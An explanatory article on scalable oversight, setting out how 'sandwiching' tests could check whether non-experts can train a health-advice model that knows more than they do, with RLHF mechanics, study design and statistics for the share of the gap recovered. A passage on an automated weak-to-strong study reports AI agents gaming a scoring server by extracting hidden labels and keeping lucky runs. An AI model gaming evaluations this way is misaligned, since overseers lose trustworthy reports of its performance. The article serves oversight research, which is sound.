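# Evaluating scalable oversight when non-experts train a model through repeated feedback

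## Why test whether non-experts can train a model that knows more than they do?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisors. It became a practical problem with large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a widely used example in 2021. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on so much text about illnesses and remedies that it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But by default it continued a prompt as some internet user might, whether or not that user was well informed. Suppose that people with no medical training now rate its answers, and that developers adjust the model towards the highly rated ones. Can those people get the model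 to give the best advice it can, and how would they know if they had?

Non-experts might well fail to train a model that knows more than they do, because its training text contains bad medicine as well as good. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that large language models have memorised more medical research than any one clinician, along with outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. A rater needs to be able to tell good medical claims from bad ones to reward the good ones reliably.

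*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes two meanings of "scalable oversight". Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. Bowman and colleagues use it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. A developer can buy more of raters' time, but extra hours from people who do not know whether two drugs interact will not settle the question. Proposed remedies include giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having capable models debate each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both, with the caveat that they might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

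### Where a rater's ignorance enters

Developers commonly turn human judgement into changes in a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Applied to health advice, one round would run as follows, in the steps that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020):

1. The current model writes two or more answers to each of a batch of health questions.
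2. Raters read the answers in pairs and choose the better one of each pair.
3. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the score.
4. The developers adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers score higher.

Then they collect answers from the adjusted model and start again.

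In the third step, the reward model learns to predict which answer raters will prefer. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as they can. If raters choose A three times out of four, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, in A's favour, whether or not A is medically sound. The fourth step then maximises the score minus a penalty, β × log(p_new / p_start), where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the adjusted model and the starting model give to the same answer. The penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the starting model but adds no medical knowledge.

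The raters' ignorance therefore enters training through their ratings, and the later steps pass it on. Its effect depends on the kind of mistake they make. Careless slips that affect both answers equally shrink the gap between their scores towards zero, and more ratings can average these slips out. When most raters share a misconception, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and more ratings only reinforce the error in the reward model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, but people's inability to evaluate hard tasks as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a method that is no longer RLHF.

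Many ratings need no special knowledge. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes the roles a rater's judgement can play, one of which is to provide evidence. A representative group of community members can provide evidence of what their community finds offensive, but raters typically need some credentials, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise, to provide evidence about a matter of fact. Health advice mostly concerns matters of fact.

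Some training also does not use human raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF among several methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on text. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as code that a program can run against tests. Cotra set aside such tasks because they can be scored without raters. For example, the rules of Go determine who has won, so a Go program can surpass every human player without any human having to recognise a good move. Cotra was concerned with "fuzzy" tasks such as advice, summaries and explanations, for which nobody can write down an adequate scoring rule.

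In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded GPT-3's answers to 150 questions from an online health service. Then 96 members of the public judged a selection of these answers, mixed with answers by doctors, without knowing the source. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. The 87% is a little too high as a false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that a supervisor accepts as right), because an answer counted as low-accuracy when most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so some were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. A reward model fitted to these verdicts would still rank the dubious answers about level with the doctors'.

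Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found lay readers more alert to errors. Their 115 participants judged fifteen chatbot replies about common complaints. Depending on the reply, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 11% to 36% agreed that an inaccurate one was accurate. A reward model could learn something from ratings like these. But Denecke and Gabarron labelled the replies themselves, without a clinician, and they had prompted an AI tool to write the bad advice, which may have made it easier to spot than the errors chatbots make in ordinary use. Neither study trained a model on its ratings.

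### What summarisation had already shown

When Cotra wrote, the nearest precedent was the work of Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. They took Reddit posts that included the posters' own short summaries, and hired labellers to make nearly 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating the posters' summaries. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plainer account of the same project, gives 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, or 65% after correcting for the labellers' preference for longer summaries.

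Feedback had therefore produced a model that outperformed a set of human demonstrations. These were not a demanding standard, since Reddit users had written them for their own posts, and OpenAI thought its models were probably still below human level. More importantly, the labellers could still judge the models' output. The researchers kept only posts from forums that the general public could understand and limited the summaries to a few dozen words, so a labeller could read everything relevant to the choice. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so there was no visible gap in expertise between the labellers and the researchers who set the standard.

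The researchers had also worked to close any such gap. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback on their performance. An earlier OpenAI project did less of this, and its labellers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, which lowered the quality of the resulting models. This coaching is a sensible way to get good summaries, but it requires someone who already knows which summaries are good.

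In a side experiment, Stiennon and colleagues optimised models harder and harder against an early reward model. Labellers found that the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One heavily optimised summary, of a post about taking up gymnastics, was misspelt, abusive and nearly nonsensical, so any reader could see that the training had gone too far. But when a model writes a fluent paragraph that recommends the wrong dose, raters who cannot see the error cannot tell when to stop training.

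Some summaries are harder to judge. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which human evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues suggested future research on tasks whose outputs people cannot easily evaluate.

### Capable but misaligned

Research on supervising such tasks has to distinguish two reasons for a bad answer. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and fail to produce it when asked. Under Bowman and colleagues' working definition, a model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention makes it perform well. Such interventions include fine-tuning, which is further training on a moderate amount of good task data, and a prompt that contains a few worked examples. The intuition is that these interventions are too small to teach the model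 most of the skill, so it must have had that skill already. A model is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task.

This definition does not require hostile aims. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a strong model, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" before any such further training. It gave George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. The model had the fact, but its continuation was not a good answer. The definition is somewhat imprecise, since "moderate" has no number attached. It also assumes that somebody can provide good task data and recognise good performance, which takes an expert on a specialist task.

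Lay users can do much worse with a model's help than the model does alone, as a medical trial shows. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ on ten scenarios written by doctors. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who worked through a scenario with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group using web search or whatever else they liked. Part of the gap arose because people left out symptoms. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and participants often did not include it in their final answer. Participants also filtered out very little of what was wrong, since 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct,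 compared with 39% of those the participants finally listed.

This was a static-model test, in which participants question a model without changing its weights. The three models also would not count as misaligned at naming conditions under Bowman and colleagues' definition, since a direct question with full details was enough. The trial did not test what would happen if people like these participants had trained the model, but it does make it hard to assume that a model's knowledge will reach the user without further work.

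### The model in the middle

Cotra's proposal was to look for tasks on which an existing model is more able than one group of people and less able than another, and to see whether the less able group can be helped to train it as well as the more able group would. The name "sandwiching" comes from the model's position between the two. Bowman and colleagues, who developed the idea into an experimental design, describe the parties in this way:

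- **Non-expert supervisors** understand what the task is for and want the model to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge, so that they cannot reliably do the task or judge it unaided.
- **The model** has most or all of the skill and knowledge that the task needs, but does not reliably apply it.
- **Expert evaluators** can judge the task properly, and they enter only after the non-experts have finished.

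The non-experts may use any tool, including the untrustworthy model itself. But they may not use any help from the experts, including conversation, labels and existing writings. In the health example, they can't use help from clinicians or the medical literature.

Cotra sketched three further cases. In each, developers first fine-tune a reference model on demonstrations and feedback from experts, then look for a way for non-experts to train a model that matches it. In the first case, the model writes short functions that solve programming puzzles. Software engineers train the reference model, and people who cannot code try to train one as good. In the second, the model answers long questions in a field such as economics or physics, and the supervisors know very little about the field. In the third, the model translates between English and French, and the supervisors are fluent in one language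 and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it. Read strictly, Bowman and colleagues' rule would exclude the dictionary too, since experts wrote it. Cotra expected the non-experts to need a lot of help. They might use models that explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, or split a problem among many people.

Non-experts train the model because they stand in for everyone in a future where a model exceeds the best specialists and there is no one better to hire. A company that just wanted a good medical model today would hire doctors to rate it. Experts evaluate the model at the end because, if the non-experts were the only judges, a model that had merely learned to look right to them would pass. With the experts' evaluation, researchers can find this failure in the laboratory before it does damage.

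In the inner loop, the non-experts give feedback, retrain the model and inspect it until they are satisfied. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method after each expert verdict. The aim is a method reliable enough to work the first time, with no expert to check it. When Bowman and colleagues took up Cotra's proposal in 2022, they said it had not yet been tested. For their first experiment, they simplified it by keeping the model fixed and using answer keys in place of experts.

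## How is such a test set up and run?

Researchers first need a task on which the model really does sit between two groups of people. If the model can't do the task at all, better supervision won't help, and if ordinary feedback already gets the best out of it, a new oversight method has nothing to improve. In 2021 Daniel Ziegler, who had worked on OpenAI's summarisation experiments, proposed four criteria for choosing a task:

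1. **An aligned metric.** There must be a trustworthy way to tell whether the model has improved, which may rest on experts or on some other source of correct answers.
2. **A narrowly superhuman model.** The model must be able to do this particular task better than the people who supervise it. Researchers can check by training a copy directly on the metric, although this may be expensive.
3. **Headroom.** Simple methods, such as training on the supervisors' ratings, should fall well short of the best possible performance. The main cause should be that the ratings reward the wrong things, rather than that the model lacks ability.
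4. **A natural plan of attack.** Researchers need an approach that they expect to beat the simple methods, and it should be no more complicated than the problem requires.

Headroom has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a more capable model scores higher, but a better training objective would raise the score much further without any gain in capability. Ziegler placed the summarisation experiments in this category. In the strong version, more capable models score no higher, or level off far below what is possible. For the health adviser, weak headroom would mean that a larger model gives better advice after training on lay ratings, but still worse than it would give after training by doctors. Strong headroom would mean that lay raters mostly reward a reassuring tone, so a larger model becomes more reassuring but no more accurate. Ziegler preferred strong headroom because the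 shortfall is then mainly a failure of alignment, and he expected future systems to look more like that.

He tried the criteria out on a hypothetical project in which a model answers questions about documents that nearly fill the amount of text it can take in at once. Each labeller sees only snippets of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), and the questions require information from several parts of the document.

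| Criterion | Score | Ziegler's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned metric | 5/5 | People who read the whole document can judge the answers. |
| Narrowly superhuman model | 3/5 | The model beats the labellers only because of an artificial limit, and questions that need several snippets may defeat the model too. |
| Headroom | 2/5 | Training on documents short enough for the labellers to read in full may already work nearly as well as anything else. Larger models would also score higher, so at best the weak version applies. |
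| Natural plan of attack | 4/5 | A fairly simple scheme exists, but it may miss evidence whose relevance takes several steps to see. |

The scheme came from William Saunders. One model learns to judge whether a snippet supports an answer. A second searches the whole document for the quotation that the first model is most likely to rate as support, and a third picks the answer with the best supporting quotation.

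The metric gets full marks because researchers can lift the restriction at any time, which turns any labeller into an expert evaluator. The health adviser's metric would score lower because clinicians are expensive and sometimes disagree, but its lay supervisors really do lack medical knowledge. In 2021 Ziegler worried that it might be hard to find models powerful enough for tests with supervisors who lack domain knowledge. This is no longer much of a worry in medicine, since the models in Bean and colleagues' trial nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full details.

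### Ignorant supervisors and restricted supervisors

Restricting supervisors is the more convenient choice. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text that the AI debaters could read but the researchers hid from the judges. When the judges were language models, the researchers could then measure the worst case with a naive judge and the best case with an expert judge who had the full text.

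A judge who has not read a text can still reason well about it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes this point about hidden information and adds that the gap between people and superhuman systems will also include differences in, for example, reasoning ability and persuasiveness. Judges who have never heard of a short story also have no misconceptions about it, whereas many people have mistaken beliefs about subjects such as antibiotics. Training on ratings reproduces the mistakes most raters share, so a test that hides a text from judges leaves out a large part of the difficulty of oversight.

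Time limits are a little more realistic. Bowman and colleagues used one in their reading task, which gave participants five minutes for questions about a story of some 5,000 words that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Their other task, exam questions on specialised subjects, relied on participants' lack of knowledge. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who ask an AI system to build software are weak supervisors partly because even those with some expertise can't spare the time and effort to spell out everything they want. A result obtained under a time limit is therefore mostly evidence about the older problem of making good use of scarce human attention, and less about supervisors who would still be wrong after a week of thinking.

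Some people recruited as non-experts turn out to know the subject. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups of five, one participant did far better unaided than the others and also beat the model. The researchers excluded both from the results because the model's ability did not fall between theirs and the experts', and they acknowledged that this created a selection effect.

Recording people's beliefs before they get any help deals with part of this problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate between two copies of an AI model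 or questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one of the statements, and chose again. This static-model test used known answers instead of expert evaluators.

Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference of about 9 percentage points. But the debate group had started at 41.3% and the consultancy group at 51.3%, so accuracy rose by about 16 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy. The difference between these changes is about 19 points, roughly twice the difference in final accuracy. If the debate group had started higher than the consultancy group, comparing only final answers would have overstated the benefit of debate by including what people already knew.

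### The procedure, step by step

Suppose that twenty office workers without medical training set out to train a health adviser. Following the two loops that Bowman and colleagues describe, the test could run like this:

1. **Baseline.** Researchers choose a starting model and a sealed set of health questions that nobody in the inner loop will see. They record the starting model's answers to the sealed questions. They also record how the office workers answer a separate sample of health questions unaided, and how confident they are. Elsewhere, clinicians train a copy of the same starting model, which becomes the expert reference model.
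2. **Non-expert feedback.** The model writes pairs of answers to a batch of practice questions, and the office workers choose the better answer in each pair. They may use whatever aids the method provides, such as another copy of the model that criticises both answers. The researchers record every choice, the confidence and time behind it, and everything the aids produced.
3. **Model update.** Developers train the model on these choices. They keep the new weights and the training settings, and measure how far the model has moved from its starting point.
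4. **Inspection.** The office workers question the updated model. They might reword a question to see whether the advice changes, or ask for the reasons behind an answer and look for contradictions. The researchers record which checks they tried and what made them suspicious.
5. **Decision to stop.** The office workers either return to step 2 or declare the adviser ready. They write down their reasons, along with a forecast of how many of its answers to the sealed questions clinicians would accept.
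6. **Expert verdict.** Clinicians grade the answers to the sealed questions without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the adviser with the expert reference model. They record each error and how much harm it could do.
7. **Redesign.** Researchers change the oversight method and start again from the original model, preferably with new participants and new sealed questions. They note what they changed and which of the clinicians' findings prompted it.

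Steps 2 to 5 form the inner loop, and steps 6 and 7 belong to the outer loop. The outer loop ends with a judgement on whether any method of the type under study is good enough. If none is, Bowman and colleagues want to know how often the methods fail and how harmful those failures are likely to be.

They don't prescribe what to record, but without detailed records a bad verdict is hard to interpret. Suppose the model keeps missing dangerous drug combinations. The office workers may have chosen the wrong answers, or they may have chosen well on the practice questions and the model generalised badly. Or they may never have asked about drug combinations when they inspected the model. Each fault calls for a different redesign.

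### The stopping decision

The test includes the decision in step 5 because it corresponds to releasing a model that no expert can check. The non-experts therefore have to both get good performance out of the model and build justified confidence that they have done so. They may succeed at only one of these. If the office workers forecast that clinicians will accept 95% of the answers but the clinicians accept 80%, the group has misjudged its model, even if the expert reference model also scores 80%.

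Stopping training too late can do as much damage as stopping too early. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones. The small models simulated the supervisors and supplied labels once rather than in repeated rounds, and known correct answers replaced the experts. When the gap in size was large, the larger model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, because it had begun to learn its supervisor's mistakes.

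Burns and colleagues measured how much a student model would gain if its training stopped at the best moment. They used the share of the gap recovered, which in their version is how far the student gets from its supervisor's level towards that of a model trained on correct labels. On language tasks, using the correct labels to choose when to stop raised this share by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over choosing with the supervisor's own labels. They call this "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method. In a test with human participants, researchers who tell the non-experts when to stop could produce a similar gain without noticing.

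*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reproduces the pattern in a simplified mathematical setting. A well-prepared student's error quickly drops below the supervisor's, but with too much training it rises back towards the supervisor's level. For the office workers, this means that a few extra rounds might make the adviser worse. Unlike the supervisor in that setting, though, they give new ratings in each round and might notice the decline. To check whether they do, researchers can keep the model from every round and have clinicians grade all the versions after the test. The final score alone wouldn't show, for example, that the third version was best and the group went on to a sixth.

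Actual studies tend to leave this decision out. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each question. This encouraged them to try different strategies, but it meant they never had to judge for themselves whether a strategy was reliable. The researchers planned to let people practise on a different task instead in follow-up work.

Zhou and colleagues used a fixed rule to decide when to stop. Their system turns a request for a website into a tree of small choices. The user picks or ranks options, or replies "don't know" or "don't care", and the loop ends when the system has visited every branch. The system then writes a requirements document, and an independent evaluator checks what fraction of the intended requirements it contains. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the documents contained 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after ordinary free-form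 conversation. In these large-scale tests, the model's weights stayed fixed, one language model played the user and another did the grading. The researchers also ran smaller checks with people. Structured questions can therefore draw out more of what a user wants, but these results don't establish whether a user would know when the document was good enough.

### Why the first attempt matters

Once a model is more capable than every expert, nobody can make the judgment in step 6, so a method that works only after clinicians have corrected it three times is of little use. Bowman and colleagues want methods to succeed on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

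A success that comes after many redesigns is weak evidence of this, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose that none of a team's methods is good enough, but each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Picking the best score also exaggerates how good a method is. If twenty methods are equally good and random error shifts each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring one will on average appear 5 to 6 points better than it is.

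Researchers can fix this by treating the redesigns as development and then running a separate test. They write down the final method, give it to new non-experts on a new task, and count only the first verdict. They would need to do this many times. At the usual 95% confidence level, even ten first-attempt successes in a row would not rule out a method that fails one time in four.

### Keeping expert knowledge out of the inner loop

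The expert exclusion rule bans expert help, labels and writings from the inner loop. A short forum post, *AI alignment prize suggestion*, calls many ways of tackling such a project "slightly cheating" and says the hardest version would let no information at all from the experts into training. No test with a language model can meet that standard if it is taken literally.

The model's pretraining data already includes text that experts wrote. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that anyone who uses a pretrained system brings in its entire pretraining dataset. The rule can't forbid this, because a health adviser trained on no medical text would have no medical knowledge for the office workers to draw out.

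This makes the test easier than the future problem, however. The office workers may improve the model's answers a lot by telling it to answer as a senior physician would, since it was trained on many pages written by senior physicians. A model better at medicine than any physician would have no examples at its own level to imitate. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage, and give the example of simple science questions, which very probably appeared in some form in their models' pretraining data. They also tested a case with less leakage, in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised models that had been pretrained on images without classification labels. These models still clearly outperformed AlexNet. So a weaker supervisor can draw knowledge out of a model that was never shown examples of the task, at least for image classification.

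Researchers can choose topics that experts have rarely explained to the public, but this approach has limits, because a language model probably knows little about a topic if experts have written nothing about it.

Most available assistants have had further training after pretraining, often on judgements from people who knew the answers. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants an assistant trained with RLHF, and they acknowledge that it had received some supervised training for tasks like theirs, because multiple-choice questions are common on the web. Carro and colleagues used debaters that developers had fine-tuned to be truthful. A debater assigned the false side of a question might have drifted towards the true one, so the researchers required each debater to stick to a consistent line.

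Researchers can largely prevent this leak by starting from a model that has had only pretraining, or by tuning it themselves on unrelated tasks. They would also have to check any extra training text. Burns and colleagues improved one set of results by first training their student models on chatbot answers without the human ratings. They warn that these answers may also have introduced some expert knowledge, because people or stronger models could have written them.

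A researcher who tells the office workers to always ask about a patient's other medicines has given them some clinical training. Cotra's proposal required that the procedure not depend on the researchers' understanding of the domain in a way that wouldn't carry over to other domains. Ziegler was less strict and accepted about as much domain-specific work as people normally put into solving a task. His position is reasonable for building a useful product, but it makes the test a weaker rehearsal for tasks that no researcher understands.

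The leak can be hard to see. Zhou and colleagues followed established software-engineering practice in dividing their target documents into five modules, such as core functions and business rules. Their system's tree of questions started from the same five headings, so the non-expert users got a professional's outline of what to think about, and it matched the outline of the document used for grading. The simulated user also had access to that document while playing someone with only a vague idea. Some of this access is legitimate, because real users do know something about what they want, but few would have a complete list of requirements in mind.

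Researchers can limit the problem by freezing the method and then applying it to several unrelated fields, where a hint about medicines wouldn't help. They can't eliminate it, because anyone who designs a health test has some idea of what doctors look for.

The outer loop can itself carry expert knowledge into the inner loop. Researchers learn something about what experts want from every expert verdict, and the next version of the method will reflect it. If clinicians report that the adviser overlooks drug interactions and the researchers add a checklist of interactions, clinical knowledge has entered the inner loop, even though no clinician has spoken to an office worker. Researchers learn less from a bare score than from a written comment, but they learn more as scores accumulate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the same difficulty in tests of whether models generalise to new domains,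 since a domain is no longer strictly new once researchers have evaluated on it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues automated the outer loop by having nine AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the share of the gap recovered. The agents found that they could extract the hidden labels from these scores by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. They also tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. A cap on submissions suppressed such tricks only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

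The study used simulated supervisors and answer keys throughout. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the study, says that the team disqualified the cheating it detected. The best remaining method recovered 97% of the gap on the development task, compared with 23% for two human researchers after a week. On tasks the agents had not worked on, it recovered 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics and worsened coding performance. The team found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the best method to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, though it tried only that method and scored it in a simple way.

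Held-out tasks thus revealed much of what the development score had hidden. The separation was still incomplete, because Wen and colleagues allowed some tuning of the methods' settings on the new tasks. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they also set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A held-out task protects against this leak only the first time it is used, because its result will influence what the researchers try next.

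### Two simplifications

Running every step with people is slow and expensive, so Bowman and colleagues define two relaxations of the full design. They recommend starting with both and removing them as it becomes clearer which techniques show promise.

With a *static model*, the non-experts try to produce the best answers they can by talking to the model, but they can't fine-tune it or look inside it. This relaxation removes the model update and every oversight method that depends on training. A failure is therefore fairly weak evidence, since the non-experts might have succeeded with the full set of tools.

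Bowman and colleagues consider a success in a static-model test nearly as informative as one in the full design, because developers could probably use the answers to train the model afterwards, given enough conversations and a large enough model. This seems too generous, because the test can't show whether the model would learn the office workers' mistakes in training. A mistake in a conversation spoils one answer, and the workers can question the model again about the next one, but a mistake they make regularly in training becomes part of the model. Burns and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its supervisor's errors within a single pass through the data.

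With *labels in place of experts*, researchers choose a task that already has an answer key, such as a multiple-choice exam, and score the results against it. They no longer need to hire anyone for step 6, but without the expert reference model they can't easily tell how well the model could have done under expert supervision. This relaxation also limits the test to questions with one unambiguous answer, which excludes most of the fuzzy tasks that Cotra had in mind. Scoring against a key also doesn't measure how harmful a failure is. The adviser would be marked equally wrong for sending someone with a harmless rash to a doctor and for telling someone to double their dose of a blood thinner.

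## How do experts compare the result with expert-supervised training?

If clinicians accept 58% of the health adviser's answers to the sealed questions, researchers still can't tell whether the office workers trained it well. The starting model might have scored 57% without any training, or doctors training the same model might also have reached only 58%. Researchers therefore need other versions of the model for comparison.

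### The arms of the comparison

A fair comparison has at least four arms, which all begin from the same starting model:

1. **Untrained baseline.** The starting model answers the sealed questions as it is.
2. **Plain non-expert feedback.** Office workers choose the better answer in each pair without any help, and developers train the model on their choices.
3. **Non-experts using the oversight method.** Other office workers from the same pool do the same job with whatever aids the method provides, such as a model that criticises both answers.
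4. **Expert supervision.** Clinicians supervise the training, which produces the expert reference model.

Without the plain-feedback arm, nobody can tell how much the method added. If plain ratings raise acceptance from 40% to 52% and the method raises it from 40% to 58%, 12 of the 18 percentage points gained would have come without the method.

Researchers also need to give each trained arm the same label budget and computing power. They have to choose whether to measure the label budget in money or in number of ratings, and the choice matters because expert judgements are slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals on real work tasks, and its expert graders took over an hour on average for each comparison. With equal spending, office workers could supply several times as many ratings as clinicians, and the result would mix the effect of their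 ignorance with the effect of their lower cost. Equal numbers of ratings are better for isolating the effect of knowledge. The computing budget should include what the critic model uses. The clinicians' arm should also get as many tuning attempts as the others, since a poorly tuned expert arm would make the non-experts look better by comparison.

Bowman and colleagues want the experts to compare the non-experts' model with one aligned under "their own careful expert supervision". This leaves open how the experts should supervise. Clinicians could work in their own way, for example by writing ideal answers and consulting the literature, or they could use the same method as the office workers, with the same critic model and rules.

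If the office workers match clinicians who worked in their own way, they have got as much out of the model as specialists ordinarily would. That is useful, but medical knowledge may still matter, because clinicians equipped with the critic model might have done better. If the office workers match clinicians who used the same method, the outcome doesn't depend on medical knowledge, at least over the range between these two groups. This second result is more relevant to future systems, because everybody will be a non-expert for them.

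A poor method can pass this second test, however. If the method mostly follows the critic model and makes little use of the ratings, both groups will end up with the same mediocre adviser. Suppose both groups reach 58% with the method, while clinicians working in their own way reach 70%. The groups then match because the method wastes the clinicians' expertise. Researchers who can afford it should run both expert arms.

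### The share of the gap recovered

Let B be the acceptance rate of the untrained baseline, N that of the model trained by non-experts with the method, and E that of the expert reference model. The share of the gap recovered is:

R = (N − B) / (E − B)

R is 0 if the non-experts achieved nothing and 1 if they matched the experts. It is negative if they made the model worse, and above 1 if they beat the experts. Research on weak-to-strong generalization uses the same ratio, with the weak supervisor's own performance as the baseline. Average reward scores from users or experts could replace acceptance rates if every arm uses the same scale.

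In a hypothetical case, each arm answers 200 separate test questions, and a panel of clinicians accepts 40% of the baseline's answers, 58% of the non-expert arm's and 70% of the expert arm's. The non-expert arm gains 18 percentage points over the baseline and the expert arm gains 30, so R = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60.

All three rates are estimates from samples. The sampling variance of a rate p from 200 questions is p(1 − p)/200. Writing v for these variances, the standard error of R is approximately:

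√(v_N + R² × v_E + (1 − R)² × v_B) / (E − B)

With the numbers above, the standard error is about 0.14. The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.32 to 0.88, so the data are compatible with a method that closes a third of the gap and with one that closes nearly all of it. Treating the 40% and the 70% as exact would wrongly narrow the interval to between 0.37 and 0.83.

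Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 1,500 questions per arm. Giving every arm the same questions can reduce this number, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, so part of the chance variation cancels out. *Mind the Band* (2026), a computer vision study, applies the same formula to image quality. To account for shared test scenes, it computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling the scenes at random and using each resample for all three models.

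The formula works badly when experts barely improve the model. If clinicians had raised acceptance only from 40% to 46%, the gap would be 6 points with a standard error of about 5, and dividing by such an uncertain number could give almost any R. Ziegler's headroom criterion requires simple training to fall well short of what is possible. This doesn't quite rule out a small gap, because a large one also requires expert training to come close to what is possible.

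### More than one group and one training run

The interval from 0.32 to 0.88 reflects only how R might change if the same trained models faced 200 other questions. A different twenty office workers might also have trained a better or worse adviser, and the same ratings can produce somewhat different models because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples.

This variation can be large enough to matter. Suppose acceptance differs between groups of office workers with a standard deviation of 6 points. A test with one group then has an interval for R from about 0.12 to 1.08, even if the expert arm varies no more than before. Unlimited test questions for every arm would only narrow the interval to between 0.21 and 0.99. Dividing the non-expert arm's 200 questions among five separately trained models, each with its own group of supervisors, would narrow it to between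 0.27 and 0.93.

Studies in other areas of machine learning have found the same thing. In *Mind the Band*, small differences between single training runs could look statistically reliable when the researchers resampled only the test scenes, even though repeated runs of one model differed by at least as much. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports recovery percentages for pairs of language models, and resampling whole models instead of pairs makes the intervals two to three times wider. Similarly, each group of supervisors and the health adviser model it trained form one unit, however many questions the model answers.

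*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of small neural network in a simple maze-like game. Reliably detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points took 3 training runs, a difference of 10 points took 11, and one of 5 points took 43. With only 64 test maps, no number of runs would have estimated one network's score to within 5 points. These figures don't transfer directly to language models, but a test with one group of non-experts and one of experts can probably detect only a very large difference between the two results.

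### What the average hides

Two advisers can both have 70% of their answers accepted, and so have the same R, but differ greatly in safety. One may fail by being vague, so its users call a doctor. The other may be clear and helpful nearly all the time but tell one user in a hundred to double a dose of blood thinner.

Reviews of AI-written code provide a milder real case. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the research organisation METR, and gave a reason for each change they would not accept. They accepted hardly more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's failures were less serious. Where the older model's code had failed automated tests, the newer model's code often worked but was untidy.

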